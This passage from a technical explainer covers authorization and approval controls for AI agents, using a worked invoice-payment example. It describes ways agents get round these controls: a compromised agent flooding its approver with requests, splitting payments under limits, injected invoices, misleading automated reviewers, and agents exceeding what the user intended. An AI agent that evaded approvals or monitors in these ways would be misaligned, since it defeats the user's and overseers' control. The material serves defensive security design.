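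A compromised agent can also deliberately wear down its approver by sending many requests. ASU allows one pending card per session and three per user, merges identical requests, limits each session to six calls a minute, and locks out an agent after three refusals. In simulations with an approver who sometimes missed changes, flooding always worked without these limits and worked 45% to 60% of the time with them. The limits give the agent fewer chances, but the approver can still make a mistake on any of them.

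Few developers get such limits by default. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven agent runtimes, and none of the seven had a limit. In five of them, a single turn by the model could create 20 pending requests.

### Standing grants

Suppose Meyer Paper has sent several invoices for one large order. Ana could approve the first payment and tick "allow similar", which creates a standing grant for the others. In ASU, the gateway builds the grant from the payment she has just approved, so the agent can't word it more generously. Her grant might contain:

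| Part of the grant | Value |
|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Tool, payee, account number and currency |
| Fields that may vary | Amount, up to €500, and payment note, up to 100 characters |
| Number of uses | 3 |
| Total | €1,000 |
| Expiry | 18:00 today |

ASU never lets recipients, accounts, file paths or web addresses vary. A limit on the total is needed because three payments of €500 would each satisfy the other limits but add up to €1,500. An ASU grant also works for only one tool in one session, so a month-long arrangement would need something more like an open payment mandate.

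A grant puts the risk into one decision, which is why "allow similar" raised the success rate of email attacks from 30% to 70% with the careless simulated approver. The grant's limits should therefore be at least as prominent to Ana as the first payment.

People who write their own rules don't necessarily decide much in advance. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, while people who decided on every action approved 40.3%. Overall, the share of excessive actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules.

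This result fits poorly with the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful, since the group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

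Software developers often make the opposite mistake and write rules that are too broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A rule that specifies only the program's name lets the agent do anything that program can do.

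### Many small payments

A rule that asks about payments above €100 doesn't stop an agent from paying €480 in 16 parts of €30. Each part is small enough to pass, and nothing connects them. A time window does, by keeping a running total like the one for a payment budget, but only over a short period. With a limit of €200 in any ten minutes, the two rules give different results for the same series:

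| Payment | Total in ten minutes | Limit per payment only | With the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First €30 | €30 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sixth €30 | €180 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Seventh €30 | €210 | Allowed | Ana must approve |

ASU's default window covers everything a user's agents do except reading. It requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within 600 seconds, and no standing grant can replace that approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, splitting a payment always succeeded without the window and never with it.

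Even with the window, €180 went through before Ana heard about it. Payments totalling €200 every ten minutes would add up to €28,800 a day, so she also needs a daily or monthly limit.

### Automated approval in Claude Code

Anthropic responded to users growing tired of approving actions by replacing most prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. This "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the built-in starting mode on every plan.

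Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that the user's narrow rules allow. Edits to project files also run without a check, because developers can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. Auto mode doesn't apply very broad rules, such as one allowing all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

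The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the action again with more reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for an action and keeps most injected instructions away from the classifier. But it also means the classifier may be unable to determine where a value came from, such as the account number in Ana's payment.

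After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the user back in. Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Test | Error | Quick decision only | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
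| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed the attempt | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

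### The case for replacing the person

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the 1,053 testers did when shown the same commands. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only six cases did the tester block a command that it had allowed. Its performance also didn't decline during long sessions. This is strong evidence that the classifier is safer than human approval for prompts that people barely read.

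Anthropic's other comparisons provide weaker evidence. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users may choose different modes for different work, and a language model graded the harm. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks' average success rate against the newest Claude models was only 0.09%, so there were few successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

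OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. It runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example from internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer refused seven, and the agent found another way to continue after four of those refusals, so a person had to deal with three requests instead of 720. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

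### The case against

A tired approver is a low standard for comparison. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to give firm guarantees.

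Automated approval is least reliable when the user's request is vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission checkers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They used 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks from an earlier stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's.

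The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that fell outside the intended limits. Stronger models didn't reliably help. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule that made the action wrong appeared nowhere in the request or in the tools' output, so the checker had no way to know it. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions again:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
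|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The best reason for keeping a person involved is that they may know something a classifier has never been given. Ana, for example, may know that one folder belongs to her business partner even though nobody has written it down. But this only helps if the right person is involved and is paying attention.

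Explicit limits don't always determine whether an action is approved. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. In nearly all of those cases, its stated reasons included the action being small, limited or reversible. A checker shouldn't approve something Ana has forbidden, even if it expects little damage.

Ana can review some actions without reviewing them all. In auto mode, Anthropic's software applies "deny" rules and explicit "ask" rules before an action reaches the classifier. A similar arrangement could always send payments, new recipients and permanent deletions to Ana, and leave routine work to a classifier. She could also state the limits in her request, such as "pay only this invoice, from the business account". When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents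 even proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Those limits were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but Ana would have to think of the limits herself and could miss some.

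## Passing authority along a chain of agents

So far, a single agent has done all of Ana's work. Now suppose her agent reads the invoice and hands the payment to a sub-agent, a second agent that specializes in payments. The sub-agent calls the bank, whose payment service calls other programs to complete the transfer. The bank has to work out whose authority the sub-agent is using. Ana also needs the sub-agent to have less authority than her own agent, which can pay any supplier and read her email.

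### Whose name is on the request

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use Ana's login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, calls this impersonation. Within the rights the token covers, the bank cannot tell the agent from Ana. The token can still have limits, such as a short lifetime or a single use, but the bank's log will record the agent's payment as Ana's, even if she never saw it.

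With delegation, the agent acts for Ana under its own name. Kasselman and colleagues put the user's identifier in a token field called `sub` (short for "subject") and the agent's in `client_id`, so the bank can check and record both.

An agent can also act on its own authority. It authenticates as itself and gets a token that doesn't identify a user. This suits a company's nightly backup, but if Ana's agent paid her invoice this way, the bank would see only an agent with permission to pay. It couldn't check whether the person behind the request had that permission too, which is how a program becomes a confused deputy. *Overlaying Governance* requires every agent to have a delegation from a user, while Kasselman and colleagues allow agents to act without one.

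The fourth model is the capability, the kind of credential that Hardy proposed for the Tymshare compiler. The credential itself carries the permission, so the bank checks what the credential allows instead of looking up what Ana or her agent may do.

| Model | What the bank sees | What its log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Ana | Ana paid Meyer Paper |
| Delegation | Ana and the agent | The agent paid Meyer Paper for Ana |
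| Own authority | The agent | The agent paid Meyer Paper |
| Capability | A credential that permits the payment | Someone with this credential paid Meyer Paper |

A capability can also name its holder, in which case the log can include the agent.

Kasselman and colleagues require audit logs to record at least the agent, the user it acted for, the resource, the requested action and the decision. Each entry also needs the time, an identifier that links related requests, and any risk assessment that influenced the decision. The log must also include later revocations and their causes. A bank can't log the agent's name when the agent impersonates the user, or the user's name when the agent acts on its own authority.

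### A token that names every agent

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits its next call. Ana's agent calls the payment sub-agent with a token that represents Ana. The sub-agent sends this token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, together with an `actor_token` that identifies the sub-agent. Without the actor token, the server could issue only an impersonation token. Ana's original token may contain a `may_act` field that names who may act for her, and the server can check the sub-agent against it.

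If the server agrees, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "make_payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent-4",
    "act": {"sub": "ana-agent-17"}
  }
}
```

Ana is the subject. The outer `act` (actor) entry names the sub-agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that called it. A third agent would add another layer on the outside, so the earliest agent is always the most deeply nested.

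The bank may use only the token's main fields and the current actor to decide whether to allow the payment. Jones describes earlier actors as "informational only". The bank can therefore record that `ana-agent-17` took part, but the standard doesn't allow it to refuse the payment out of distrust for that agent.

The names also don't narrow the permission. Ana's agent had the scope `make_payments`, and so does the sub-agent. If ten agents joined the chain, the last could still pay anyone. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a delegation chain is different from attenuating it, because the infrastructure doesn't compute and enforce a reduction in the grant at each step. An authorization server can issue a narrower token, such as one whose authorization details specify €480 and Meyer Paper's account. Jones suggests limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but the standard doesn't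 require a server to narrow anything.

A careless request can give the sub-agent access that nobody intended. When a client requests several scopes for several services, the token covers every scope at every service. Suppose the sub-agent needs `read` access to invoices in Ana's accounting software and `write` access to make payments at her bank. If it requests one token with both scopes for both services, it can also change her accounting records and read her bank statements. A separate token for each service would avoid this.

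The exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, either. If Ana revokes her agent's token, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the authorization server has its own way of passing on the revocation.

Services also lack a common way to verify the chain. *AI Identity* (2026), an April review of standards, found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace the authorization back to a person. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a June draft, proposes common rules for preserving and validating the chain. Its six variants differ in how much of the chain they disclose, so a company could hide some of its subcontractors from the bank. Verifying more reliably who is in the chain wouldn't reduce what the last agent can do.

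### Naming the agent on the consent screen

The token above names the agents after Ana has already consented. In ordinary OAuth, the consent screen names the client application, which may run several agents. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed a parameter called `requested_actor` that would tell the authorization server which agent the user was authorizing. The agent would prove its identity when the application exchanged the authorization code for a token. That token would record Ana's delegation to the agent through the application.

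That draft expired in February 2026, and its IETF page lists no replacement. The closest later work is *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), which is meant to represent actors and their types consistently across several kinds of token. It deals with the tokens more than with the consent screen, and it isn't a declared successor. Its April version was set to expire on 1 November 2026. Hardt's AAuth instead gives every agent its own key from the start.

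### Limits that a sub-agent can't remove

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time a program passes it on. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon resembles a web cookie with a list of conditions, called caveats, that must all be true for the credential to work.

The method uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key or work out the key from the code. For Ana's payment, the codes might be:

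```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "macaroon 5129")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = pay")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "account = DE89370400440532013000")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 480.00 EUR")
```

The bank keeps the key *k*. It gives Ana's agent the identifier, the first caveat and the code *s1*, so the agent can make payments. The agent adds Meyer Paper's account and the €480 limit. It then gives the sub-agent the identifier, all three caveats and *s3*, but none of the earlier codes.

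When the sub-agent asks to pay, the bank starts from *k* and recomputes each code in turn. If its last code matches *s3*, nobody has removed or altered a caveat. The bank then checks the requested payment against every caveat.

The sub-agent can add a caveat because each code serves as the key for the next one. To remove the €480 limit, it would need *s2*, which it never received and can't calculate from *s3*.

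| What the sub-agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds "before 18:00" | The macaroon works only until 18:00 |
| Adds "amount <= 4800.00 EUR" | The limit remains €480, because both caveats apply |
| Deletes the €480 caveat | The bank's code doesn't match |
| Changes the account number | The bank's code doesn't match |
| Pays €480 twice | Both payments pass, unless the bank counts uses |

The last row shows the same budget problem that payment mandates have, and delegation makes it worse. Ana's agent could give the same macaroon to two sub-agents, each of which could pay €480. Zhou and Zhang's survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), gives a similar example in which the user wants only one item but two purchasing agents may each buy one. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that existing ways of preventing scope from widening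 don't track who currently holds a spendable budget.

The solution is a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the budget in one indivisible step before spending it. Retries are harder to handle with agents than with ordinary programs. Zhou and Zhang warn that after a timeout, an agent may make a new plan, split the payment or switch tools, so the second attempt no longer resembles the first. An idempotency key won't help unless the software connects both attempts to the same invoice.

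### What macaroons leave to their users

Macaroons protect a limit only after someone has added it. If a malicious invoice causes Ana's agent to pass on its original macaroon, the sub-agent can pay anyone. Ordinary code in the harness should therefore add the payee and amount from Ana's approval, instead of leaving this to the language model. Some systems do use a model for this step. According to Zhou and Zhang, one such design, CAPMAS, selects the scope by its meaning and then uses macaroons to prevent later agents from widening it. The macaroons don't correct an initial scope that is too broad.

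Macaroons are also bearer credentials, and their HMAC codes prove little to an outsider such as Ana's accountant, because checking them requires a secret key. Public keys avoid the second problem. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) defines and studies the security of both the HMAC version and a certificate-based version, which Birgisson and colleagues had also outlined.

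Developers can combine macaroons with OAuth. In his slides, Madden (2024) expresses standard token fields, such as scope, audience and expiry, as caveats. When a service checks a token with the authorization server, the server returns the earliest expiry time in the chain. Madden's design also supports discharge macaroons, which another service issues to confirm that a condition holds. Ana's approval service could issue one to confirm that she had accepted the payment, but it would still need to show her what she was accepting. Madden's main objection to macaroons is that they have no standard. He adds that developers don't much like the most widely used library.

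Several agent protocols have adopted the same idea using signatures. *InterSAGE* (2026), a paper on how agents communicate, describes one called AIP. Each AIP token combines identity, narrowed permissions and a history of who passed it on. Agents can append to a token but can't change what it already contains. One of AIP's formats uses Biscuit, a public-key relative of the macaroon.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) gives each sub-agent a separate child token, signed by the delegating agent. It treats a request for a child with more authority than its parent as malformed. To check a token, the enforcement point works back from the sub-agent to the original grant. At each step, it verifies the signature, compares the child's limits with those its parent had at the time of delegation, and looks for revocations, without relying on stored results from earlier checks. Separate rules determine which types of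 agent may delegate to which, and how long the chain may be. In Ana's case, a rule could let her agent use a payment sub-agent but prevent that sub-agent from delegating to another.

All these designs need a way to determine whether one permission is narrower than another. This is easy for amounts such as €480 and €500. It is less clear whether permission to "tidy the accounts folder" is narrower than permission to "edit documents", and *Overlaying Governance* leaves such orderings to the people who know each application.

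A system can also lose a limit when it translates an approval into a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that means only "send email". The mail service validates the credential properly and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a comparison of effects, which in simplified form is:

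effects the credential permits ⊆ effects the user approved

For the second half of Ana's request, the credential would need to include her accountant's address and the receipt's digest. If the mail service can't read these limits, an enforcement point in front of it has to apply them.

### Carrying the details through the bank

Once the sub-agent's request reaches the bank, separate internal programs may check for fraud, update Ana's balance and send the money. If they pass along the sub-agent's access token, someone who finds it in a log or crash report could use it for a new payment. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, proposes that the programs instead pass along a token for a single transaction.

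The program that receives the request exchanges the access token at a central service inside the bank. The transaction token for Ana's payment might contain:

```
{
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461500,
  "aud": "bank.internal",
  "txn": "97b1...",
  "sub": "ana-7731",
  "req_wl": "gateway.bank.internal",
  "scope": "pay.supplier",
  "tctx": {
    "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
    "amount": "480.00",
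    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

The `tctx` field, for transaction context, holds details that must stay the same throughout the payment. The `req_wl` field names the program that requested the token. Each program along the way checks the token's signature and expiry time, confirms that the token is for the bank's own systems, and passes it on unchanged. If the fraud checker tried to change €480 to €4,800, the program that sends the money could detect the mismatch.

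The central service may issue a replacement token partway through. It can narrow the permitted actions or add facts, but it can't widen those actions or change the transaction identifier, the subject or the domain where the token works. When asked for the first token, the service must reject the request if it can't determine the scope of the token it received, so that it doesn't treat an unknown limit as no limit.

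The draft recommends the `tctx` field but doesn't require it, and leaves its use up to each program. Putting the amount in a signed token helps little if the balance program ignores it. The details in the field also come from what the bank received or calculated, so if the sub-agent had already changed the account number and the bank never compared it with Ana's approval, the transaction token would carry the wrong account through every later step.

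An attacker who steals a transaction token can reuse it until it expires, usually within minutes. Programs can prevent this by recording transaction identifiers, but copies of the same program may not share those records. The token is valid only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, so it can't carry Ana's approval from her agent's company to the bank. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend a separate OAuth mechanism for that step.

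*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the format for chains of agents within a domain. Whenever one agent hands over to another, the central service replaces the token, updating a field about the agents but keeping the original `sub` and `act` values. In ordinary token exchange, `act` names the current agent, so developers who use both formats have to remember that the field's meaning differs between them.

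### Looking up relationships instead

A permission inside a token stays fixed until the token expires. *Overlaying Governance* instead stores delegations in a central graph and checks them whenever an agent tries to act. It builds on relationship-based access control, which derives permissions from facts such as "Bob can view this folder" and "this document is in that folder".

An agent may use a resource only if it meets two conditions. It must have an active session in the part of the organization that contains the resource, and a chain of delegations must connect it to a person who has permission. In set notation,

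allowed = permitted people ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents those people delegated to)

The paper gives an example in which Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. Bob may view an engineering folder that contains a design document, and the agent has a session in the engineering department, so the agent can view the folder too. If the hour ends or an administrator removes the session from the department, the next permission check fails, and nobody has to find and cancel a token. If Bob loses access to the folder, the agent loses it as well, unless someone else with access has also delegated to the agent.

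Ana could use six types of delegation. She can delegate everything, only certain actions or resources, or authority that depends on a condition. She can also set a time limit, require several people to agree, or limit the depth, which is the number of further delegations allowed. A depth of zero would prevent her agent from delegating at all, and a depth of one would let it delegate to the payment sub-agent, which could not delegate further.

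The graph handles folders more naturally than payments. *Overlaying Governance* limits which resources an agent can access, because listing every action it might take is impractical. Access to Ana's business account doesn't determine how much the agent may send or to whom, so the €480 limit would need an extra condition that the enforcement point checks against the payment. The design also assumes a central trust domain that every agent can reach. That is reasonable within one company, but Ana's bank is unlikely to consult a graph that her agent's provider controls. The bank could accept a macaroon or signed token instead, because it can check either one without contacting the provider.

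### Revoking one of several delegations

Delegations can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues note, so an agent may receive the same authority by more than one route. Suppose Ana has an invoice agent and a bookkeeping agent, both of which let the payment agent pay Meyer Paper. The payment agent in turn uses a receipt agent:

```
Ana -> invoice agent     -> payment agent -> receipt agent
Ana -> bookkeeping agent -> payment agent
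```

If Ana withdraws the invoice agent's delegation to the payment agent, the payment agent still has authority through the bookkeeping agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority in such cases. Let *G* be the graph of delegations, *R* the delegations Ana withdraws, and reach(*G*) the agents that some unbroken chain connects to Ana. The agents that lose authority are

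reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

In words, they are the agents Ana could reach before the withdrawal but can't reach after it. Simpler methods give the wrong answer in several situations:

| What Ana withdraws | Who should lose authority | Simpler method | Its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent's delegation | Nobody | Cancel the payment agent and everything after it | Both later agents stop working |
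| The same, with no bookkeeping agent and a receipt agent at another company | The payment and receipt agents | Cancel only agents at the first company | The receipt agent keeps its authority |
| Both delegations to the payment agent | The payment and receipt agents | Work out each withdrawal separately and combine the results | Nobody loses authority |

In the last case, each withdrawal alone changes nothing because the other route remains, so combining the two separate results also shows no change. Ana might make both withdrawals together after discovering that the payment agent was compromised. In tests on random graphs with shared agents, combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

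Liu, Yu and Jiang also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of them, at least one agent had several sources of authority. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals. Cancelling everything after the withdrawn delegation gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and cancelling only within one company did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, as expected, because it calculates the definition directly. The other methods' error rates are more informative, but they come from workflows the researchers designed and may be different in ordinary companies.

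VERA also lets an outside service check a revocation without asking a central authority. Each company signs the delegations it issues and a complete list of the delegations each of its agents has accepted. Without that list, someone could make the payment agent look cut off by leaving out the bookkeeping agent's delegation. Checking the proof took a median of 464 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents. A service does this when it receives a revocation, not for every tool call.

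The method assumes that any one route is enough to authorize an action. If Ana's business required both the invoice agent and the bookkeeping agent to authorize a payment, withdrawing either delegation should stop it, but the formula would still allow it. Each permission also needs its own graph. If the bookkeeping agent had authorized payments only up to €50, the payment agent should keep that limited permission but lose the permission to pay €480. Liu, Yu and Jiang acknowledge that authority that depends on the route requires a different rule.

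Knowing which agents should stop doesn't deliver the message to the services that must refuse them. Liu, Yu and Jiang leave delivery to other software but suggest how to estimate the risk. If an agent performs *v* actions a minute, a service keeps old authorization results for *T* minutes, and news of a revocation takes another *d* minutes to arrive, the agent may perform up to

v × (T + d)

actions after Ana withdraws its authority. At two payments a minute, with results that last five minutes and a one-minute delay, that is 12 payments. A service can reduce *T* by checking more often, and a limit on the total bounds the loss in the meantime.

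If the revocation arrives before the payment's outcome is known, and the €480 came from a shared budget, the budget service should keep that amount reserved until the bank reports the outcome, as Zhou and Zhang suggest for purchases. Otherwise, the bookkeeping agent could spend the same €480 again.

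## What network controls can and cannot enforce

Checks on delegation protect Ana only when a request reaches a service that performs them. Suppose her agent runs a script to sort invoices, and the script sends copies to a stranger's server. The stranger has no reason to check anyone's authority, and the harness received only a call to run the script. Outbound control, which limits the connections a program can open to other computers, could stop the copies from leaving.

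In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that perfect checks on tool calls are useless if the agent can still connect to any address on the internet.

Outbound rules work only if programs have no way around them. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, gives an agent in a Docker container no network connection. The agent's programs must send requests through a private channel to a trusted proxy outside the container, so a script that ignores the proxy settings can't connect to anything. Kubernetes, a system for running many containers, needs a network plugin that enforces the restrictions, and the operator has to check that the plugin does so.

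### What the network can see

Most of the agent's traffic uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A network device that doesn't decrypt it can still see the destination's address and port, the amount of data and usually the host name, which a program normally sends unencrypted when it connects. For Ana's payment, the device might see `payments.bank.example` and a few kilobytes of data. It can't read the payment amount or reliably infer it from the size of the request, since a request to pay €4,800 is only one character longer than a request to pay €480.

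*TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues published in March 2026, describes how a program can encrypt even the host name. An observer can then tell which hosting provider the program is contacting, but not which of the provider's sites. If Meyer Paper and a stranger use the same provider, a filter that can identify only the provider can't allow one and block the other. Address lookups may still reveal the name, but programs can encrypt those too.

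OpenShell's proxy gets more information because programs have to request each connection from it. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy checks the host, the port and the program making the request. It identifies the program by a digest of its file, so a different program with the same file name doesn't get its access. By default, the proxy also decrypts the traffic, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination.

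The proxy can therefore read the payment, but it checks individual requests only if the operator adds rules for them. Without those rules, the agent can send any web request to an allowed host. For ordinary web services, the rules cover the HTTP method, such as `GET` for reading or `POST` for submitting, and the path, but not the payment amount. By default, the proxy logs violations but still forwards the requests. An operator who wrote a read-only rule for Ana's bank but left that setting unchanged would find a payment in the log after the proxy had forwarded it. NVIDIA recommends starting with the default to test the rules, then switching to a mode that blocks violations.

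NVIDIA also warns that data can leak through any allowed destination. Ana's agent has to reach her email service to send the receipt, and that service can deliver her files to anyone.

### Four protections and one extra zero

Suppose Ana has approved a payment of €480, but the bank's payment service receives a request for €4,800 to the same account. The amount is in the request's body, with the other payment details. The agent may have requested €4,800, or it may have requested €480 and the bank's load balancer may have changed the amount. A load balancer distributes requests among a company's servers and often decrypts them first.

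A destination allowlist makes no difference in either case, because both requests go to the bank.

With ordinary TLS, only the server has to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the agent also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* specifies how to make an access token sender-constrained by tying it to that certificate. TLS also detects changes to data in transit, but only within a single connection. If the agent's connection ends at a load balancer, the load balancer can change the request, such as the amount of a payment, before passing it on, and TLS won't detect the change.

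DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, also ties a token to a key, but it puts the proof in the request itself. The agent's software signs a new proof for each request, with contents like these:

```
{
  "jti": "e1j3...",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.bank.example/payments",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "ath": "fUHy..."
}
```

A DPoP proof contains a unique identifier, the request's HTTP method and address, the time and a digest of the access token. It does not cover the request body, so if the amount is in the body, the same proof fits a payment of €480 or €4,800. *OAuth DPoP* (Fett et al., 2023) leaves out the body to keep the mechanism simple and relies on TLS to protect it.

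In *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion in an OpenID Foundation working group, a participant warned that someone who obtained a genuine payment request might reuse its token and proof with a different amount or account. A bank can reject a proof it has already received, but Fett et al. note that this may not be feasible when several servers share an address and keep no common record. Rejecting reused proofs also doesn't help if the load balancer changes a request before the server first receives it. The DPoP standard allows extra signed data, so a bank could require each proof to include a digest of the request body.

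HTTP message signatures provide a standard way to do this. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, let the sender choose which parts of a message to sign. The signature can't cover the body directly, so the sender puts the body's digest in a separate field and signs that field:

```
POST /payments
Host: payments.bank.example
Authorization: ...
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E...:
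Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "authorization"
    "content-digest");created=1796461200;nonce="...";keyid="ana-agent-17"
Signature: sig1=:...:

{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR"}
```

The payment service must verify the signature and recompute the digest from the body it received. If it skips the second step, it will not notice if the amount was changed. Programmers can easily overlook a missing check because genuine requests succeed with or without it, so Backman and colleagues recommend testing with invalid signatures too.

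The choice of signed fields also matters. Kasselman and colleagues point out that signing the "request target" normally covers the path but not the host. If a bank's test and live systems accepted the same keys, a payment signed for one could be valid on the other. The example above avoids this by signing the full address. It also includes a nonce, which lets the bank detect a second copy of the request.

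Here is how each protection handles the extra zero, assuming that the payment service itself checks the message signature:

| Protection | The agent asks for €4,800 | The load balancer changes €480 to €4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination allowlist | Accepted | Accepted |
| Mutual TLS | Accepted | Accepted |
| DPoP | Accepted | Accepted |
| Message signature with body digest | Accepted | Refused |
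| Comparison with the payment Ana approved | Refused | Refused |

A valid message signature proves that someone with the agent's key signed the request and that the signed parts haven't changed since, but not that Ana approved it. If an invoice misleads the agent into asking for €4,800, the agent's software will still sign the request.

The signature can still help connect the request to her approval. In the example, it covers the `Authorization` field, which could contain a token for the €480 payment. Nobody can then replace that token without invalidating the signature. The payment service still has to compare the €480 in the token with the amount in the request body.

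### Why decryption breaks a connection's identity

Mutual TLS identifies the two ends of one connection. If an intermediary decrypts the traffic and opens a new connection, the agent's identity doesn't carry over.

At the bank, the load balancer checks the agent's certificate, but the payment service behind it has no connection to the agent. The load balancer has to report the certificate it received to the payment service, and the IETF standard doesn't specify how. The payment service must rely on this report and make sure that no other program can forge one.

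On Ana's side, OpenShell's proxy has a similar problem. It doesn't hold the agent's private key, so it can't identify itself to the bank as the agent. NVIDIA tells operators to turn off decryption for services that require the client's own certificate. The proxy then relays the encrypted traffic without reading it, so it can't apply rules to individual requests or insert credentials it hides from the agent. An operator could give the proxy the agent's key instead, but the bank would then be identifying the proxy.

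Message signatures avoid this conflict because they travel with the request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this kind of authentication where intermediaries decrypt traffic, but warn that someone might reuse a signed message outside its intended context. To reduce that risk, they suggest giving each message a short lifetime, a named recipient and a single-use value.

Intermediaries can also invalidate signatures by accident. If one compresses the body differently, the digest changes and the message needs a new signature. If OpenShell's proxy replaces a placeholder with Ana's real access token, any signature that covers the token must be created after the replacement.

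### Approving connections in NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw agents inside OpenShell and can ask a person about each new destination. As NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* explains, OpenShell blocks a connection that isn't in its policy and lists it in a terminal window. For Ana's payment, the entry might contain:

```
Host     payments.bank.example
Port     443
Program  /usr/bin/python3
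Request  POST /payments
```

The last line appears only if the information is available. The operator can approve the entry, reject it, or approve everything on the list after one confirmation.

These details come from the connection itself, so they are better evidence than the agent's description of what it is doing. But they don't include the payee or the amount. The program's name doesn't help much either, because Python, for example, can run almost any script.

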